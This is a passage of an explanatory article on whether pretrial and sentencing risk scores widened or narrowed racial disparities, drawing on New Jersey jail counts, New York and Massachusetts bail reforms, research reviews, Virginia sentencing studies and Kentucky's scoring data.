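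New Jersey Courts has repeated the count every October since. The table combines figures from both reports.

| One-day count | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| 2018 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 2022 | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| 2024 | 56% | 23% | 21% |

The Black share rose to nearly 60 percent in 2020 and stayed there in 2021. In a report on that year, the New Jersey Judiciary acknowledged that some racial disparities had widened. The share has fallen every year since, but in 2024 it was still slightly above its level before the reform. Black people made up 15.2 percent of the state's residents in the 2020 census.

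The Black share of women in jail fell from 44 percent in 2012 to 34 percent in 2018, then rose to 47 percent by 2024. Few women are in jail, so their figures fluctuate more than men's.

Among defendants released before trial, the racial gap in time to first release did narrow in the state. In 2014, Black defendants waited an average of 10.7 days and white defendants waited 5.3. By 2017, the averages were 5.0 and 2.9 days. The gap shrank from 5.4 days to 2.1, and Black defendants' average wait went from about twice as long as white defendants' to 1.7 times as long. These averages count anyone released on the day of arrest, including people who received only a summons, as waiting one day.

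The figures for people arrested on a warrant also include those who were never released before trial. Average time in jail fell by 10.3 days for Black defendants and 5.2 days for white defendants. If Black defendants' stays were initially about twice as long as white defendants', as they were for first releases, the proportional drop would be roughly the same for both groups. That would be consistent with an unchanged Black share of the jail population.

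The judiciary advises caution about small changes because the 2014 records were poor. Police had fingerprinted 24 percent of defendants in 2016, compared with 88 percent in 2017, so people were harder to follow through the older data. The drop in waiting times is too large to dismiss for that reason. But it coincided with the near-abolition of cash bail and a deadline for first hearings, both of which would have helped whichever group had been waiting longest, even without a risk score.

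MDRC's *New Jersey Criminal Justice Reform Advancing Racial Equity (NJ CARE) Study* was designed to measure the reform's effects more carefully. It compares each racial group with its own earlier trend, using nearly 900,000 arrests from 2014 through 2017. The reform improved some outcomes for both Black and white people, but, as in the invented county, this doesn't necessarily mean the gap between them narrowed.

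### Before the case reaches a judge

Much of New Jersey's racial gap exists before a judge makes a release decision. From 2020 to 2023, Black people received 44 to 45 percent of all criminal complaints each year, but 52 to 54 percent of those issued with a warrant. A warrant means jail until a first hearing. Judges deciding on release therefore began with a group that was already more than half Black. The jails were 56 to 60 percent Black in roughly the same years.

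These percentages don't measure how much each stage adds to the gap. The jail counts include people serving sentences, and anyone held for months is more likely to be in jail on the day of the count than someone held overnight. The score may also have contributed to the gap, since police can consult it before seeking a warrant. But even if judges treated everyone who reached them identically, the racial makeup of the jails would be far from that of the state's population.

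The seriousness of charges also differs by race. In the 2024 count, 71 percent of Black people in jail faced first- or second-degree charges, the two most serious levels, compared with 66 percent of Hispanic people and 49 percent of white people. A reform that releases people with minor charges and detains those with serious ones will therefore tend to raise the Black share of the jail population. That could happen even if judges treat people with the same charge alike, and the jail figures can't show whether they do. The charges themselves may also reflect unequal decisions by police and prosecutors.

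### Bail reform without scores

New York's experience suggests that New Jersey's pattern doesn't depend on using a score. New York restricted money bail in January 2020 without tying release to a score. The Vera Institute of Justice found that 84 percent fewer people entered jail with bail set below $1,000 that month than a year earlier. But Black residents of New York City were 6.3 times as likely as white residents to be in jail in January 2020, up from 5.4 times in January 2019. In the counties Vera sampled outside the city, the ratio rose from 5.2 to 5.7.

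Vera concludes that the reform may have made racial disparities worse, but that depends on the measure. In New York, the ratio of the Black jailing rate to the white rate rose from 5.4 to 6.3. Suppose the city had jailed 540 of every 100,000 Black residents and 100 of every 100,000 white residents, and the reform cut these rates to 378 and 60. The ratio would rise just as it did, but the difference between the rates would fall from 440 to 318. The Black rate would have fallen by more people per 100,000 than the white rate (162 versus 40), but by a smaller percentage (30% versus 40%).

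In Massachusetts, researchers studied an effort to have judges consider what a defendant could afford to pay. The state's jail population had fallen since 2017, but almost exclusively among white people, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. The racial gap therefore widened by any measure. Neither state ran a controlled comparison, and other changes could have contributed. But gaps have also widened after reforms in which algorithms played no central part, so a wider gap after a reform isn't necessarily due to an algorithm.

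### What reviews of the research find

Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, reviewed 21 articles, published up to July 2023, about 13 risk tools. Most of the tools were for pretrial decisions, but the review also covered sentencing and juvenile cases. They examined whether courts treated racial or ethnic groups more unequally after adopting a tool, which is a different question from whether the tool predicts equally well for each group.

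Ten articles reported that the tool neither created a disparity nor made an existing one worse. Eight reported that disparities shrank. Three reported that the tool had harmed a minority group relative to others, and only one of those three received a strong quality score.

Lawson and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that tools worsen disparities, and that tools can help reduce them. The count gives weaker support to the supporters' second claim, which requires gaps to narrow, because only eight of the 21 articles reported that. If a court adopts a score and its large racial gap stays the same, the result eases the worry that scores do harm but doesn't meet the hope that they correct judges.

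The studies' quality limits how much confidence either reading deserves. Lawson and colleagues think the best design compares decisions before and after a court adopts a tool, but they found few good studies that used it. Small studies can also easily find no change when there was one.

Detention can fall for minority groups without the racial gap narrowing. In their earlier review, Viljoen and co-authors found only six studies of race published by August 2017. In five, fewer people from minority groups went to jail or another restrictive placement after a tool was adopted, but those groups benefited more than white people in only two. Viljoen and co-authors considered the evidence too weak to support a conclusion in either direction.

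Mecklenburg County had the more common result. Arnold Ventures, the PSA's funder, reports that detention there fell at an equal rate for Black and white defendants and that the score did not appear to reduce existing disparities. MDRC found no racial difference in bail or detention among defendants at the same risk level. If judges already treat people at the same risk level alike, there is little of this kind of bias for a score to correct. Any remaining gap would come from differences in risk level between the two groups, which the score does not correct.

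The Dane County trial also found no significant effect on racial fairness, but the score changed so few decisions there that it had little chance to change the gap.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Courts have also used scores in sentencing, but this evidence is less direct because judges there are punishing people already convicted. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines Virginia, which began giving judges scores in felony cases in the early 2000s. One aim was to keep nonviolent offenders with low scores out of jail and prison. Judges could still decide otherwise, and they followed fewer than half of the recommendations against incarceration.

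Stevenson and Doleac compared people eligible for scoring with people who were not, before and after scores were adopted. They found no statewide effect on racial disparities, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The racial gap did grow in the courts where a low score seemed to increase leniency the most.

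They give two reasons. Black defendants had higher scores, so they received fewer recommendations for leniency. Judges were also more likely to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

Judicial discretion helped young defendants in Virginia, whom judges often treated leniently despite their high scores. After the state adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points and their sentences grew 12 percent longer, both relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent if judges had followed every recommendation. A rule against overrides would have ended this leniency toward young defendants as well as judges' greater leniency toward white defendants.

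Two experiments suggest that people can respond differently to the same score depending on whom it describes. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave judges written descriptions of criminal cases, varying the defendant's wealth but not race, and asked for a sentence. Adding a risk assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor one. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict defendants' behavior with and without a score, and found that scores tended to raise their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. Neither experiment involved real bail hearings, so they don't show how common such unequal responses are in court.

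### The score or its use

Racial gaps have mostly stayed about the same where courts adopted scores. The best evidence that a gap narrowed is New Jersey's shorter waits, though the state's other reforms could explain them. A gap widened most clearly in Kentucky's bail orders, where researchers can estimate how much of the gap came from the score and how much from the way it was used.

Black defendants in Kentucky averaged 6.4 points and white defendants 5.3, on a scale where 14 points meant high risk. Albright found that records of missed court dates, felony convictions and violent convictions contributed most to the difference. The state's points table added two points for missing court in an earlier misdemeanor or felony case and one each for a past felony conviction and a past violent conviction (reproduced in McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). As a result, somewhat more Black defendants scored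 too high to get a recommendation for release.

If judges had followed every recommendation and required money bail from everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points. The score and its cutoff therefore account for about a third of the gap, and judges' departures from the recommendations account for the other six points. Most of those six points probably reflect differences between counties, since most of the law's unequal effect came from those differences.

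Even if judges had followed every recommendation, the racial gap in release without money bail would have been about two percentage points wider than before the law. In Albright's data, judges released about 31 percent of white defendants and 30 percent of Black defendants without money bail before the law. Full compliance would have raised those figures to roughly 90 and 87 percent, and the share of Black defendants who had to post money would have fallen from 70 percent to about 13 percent.
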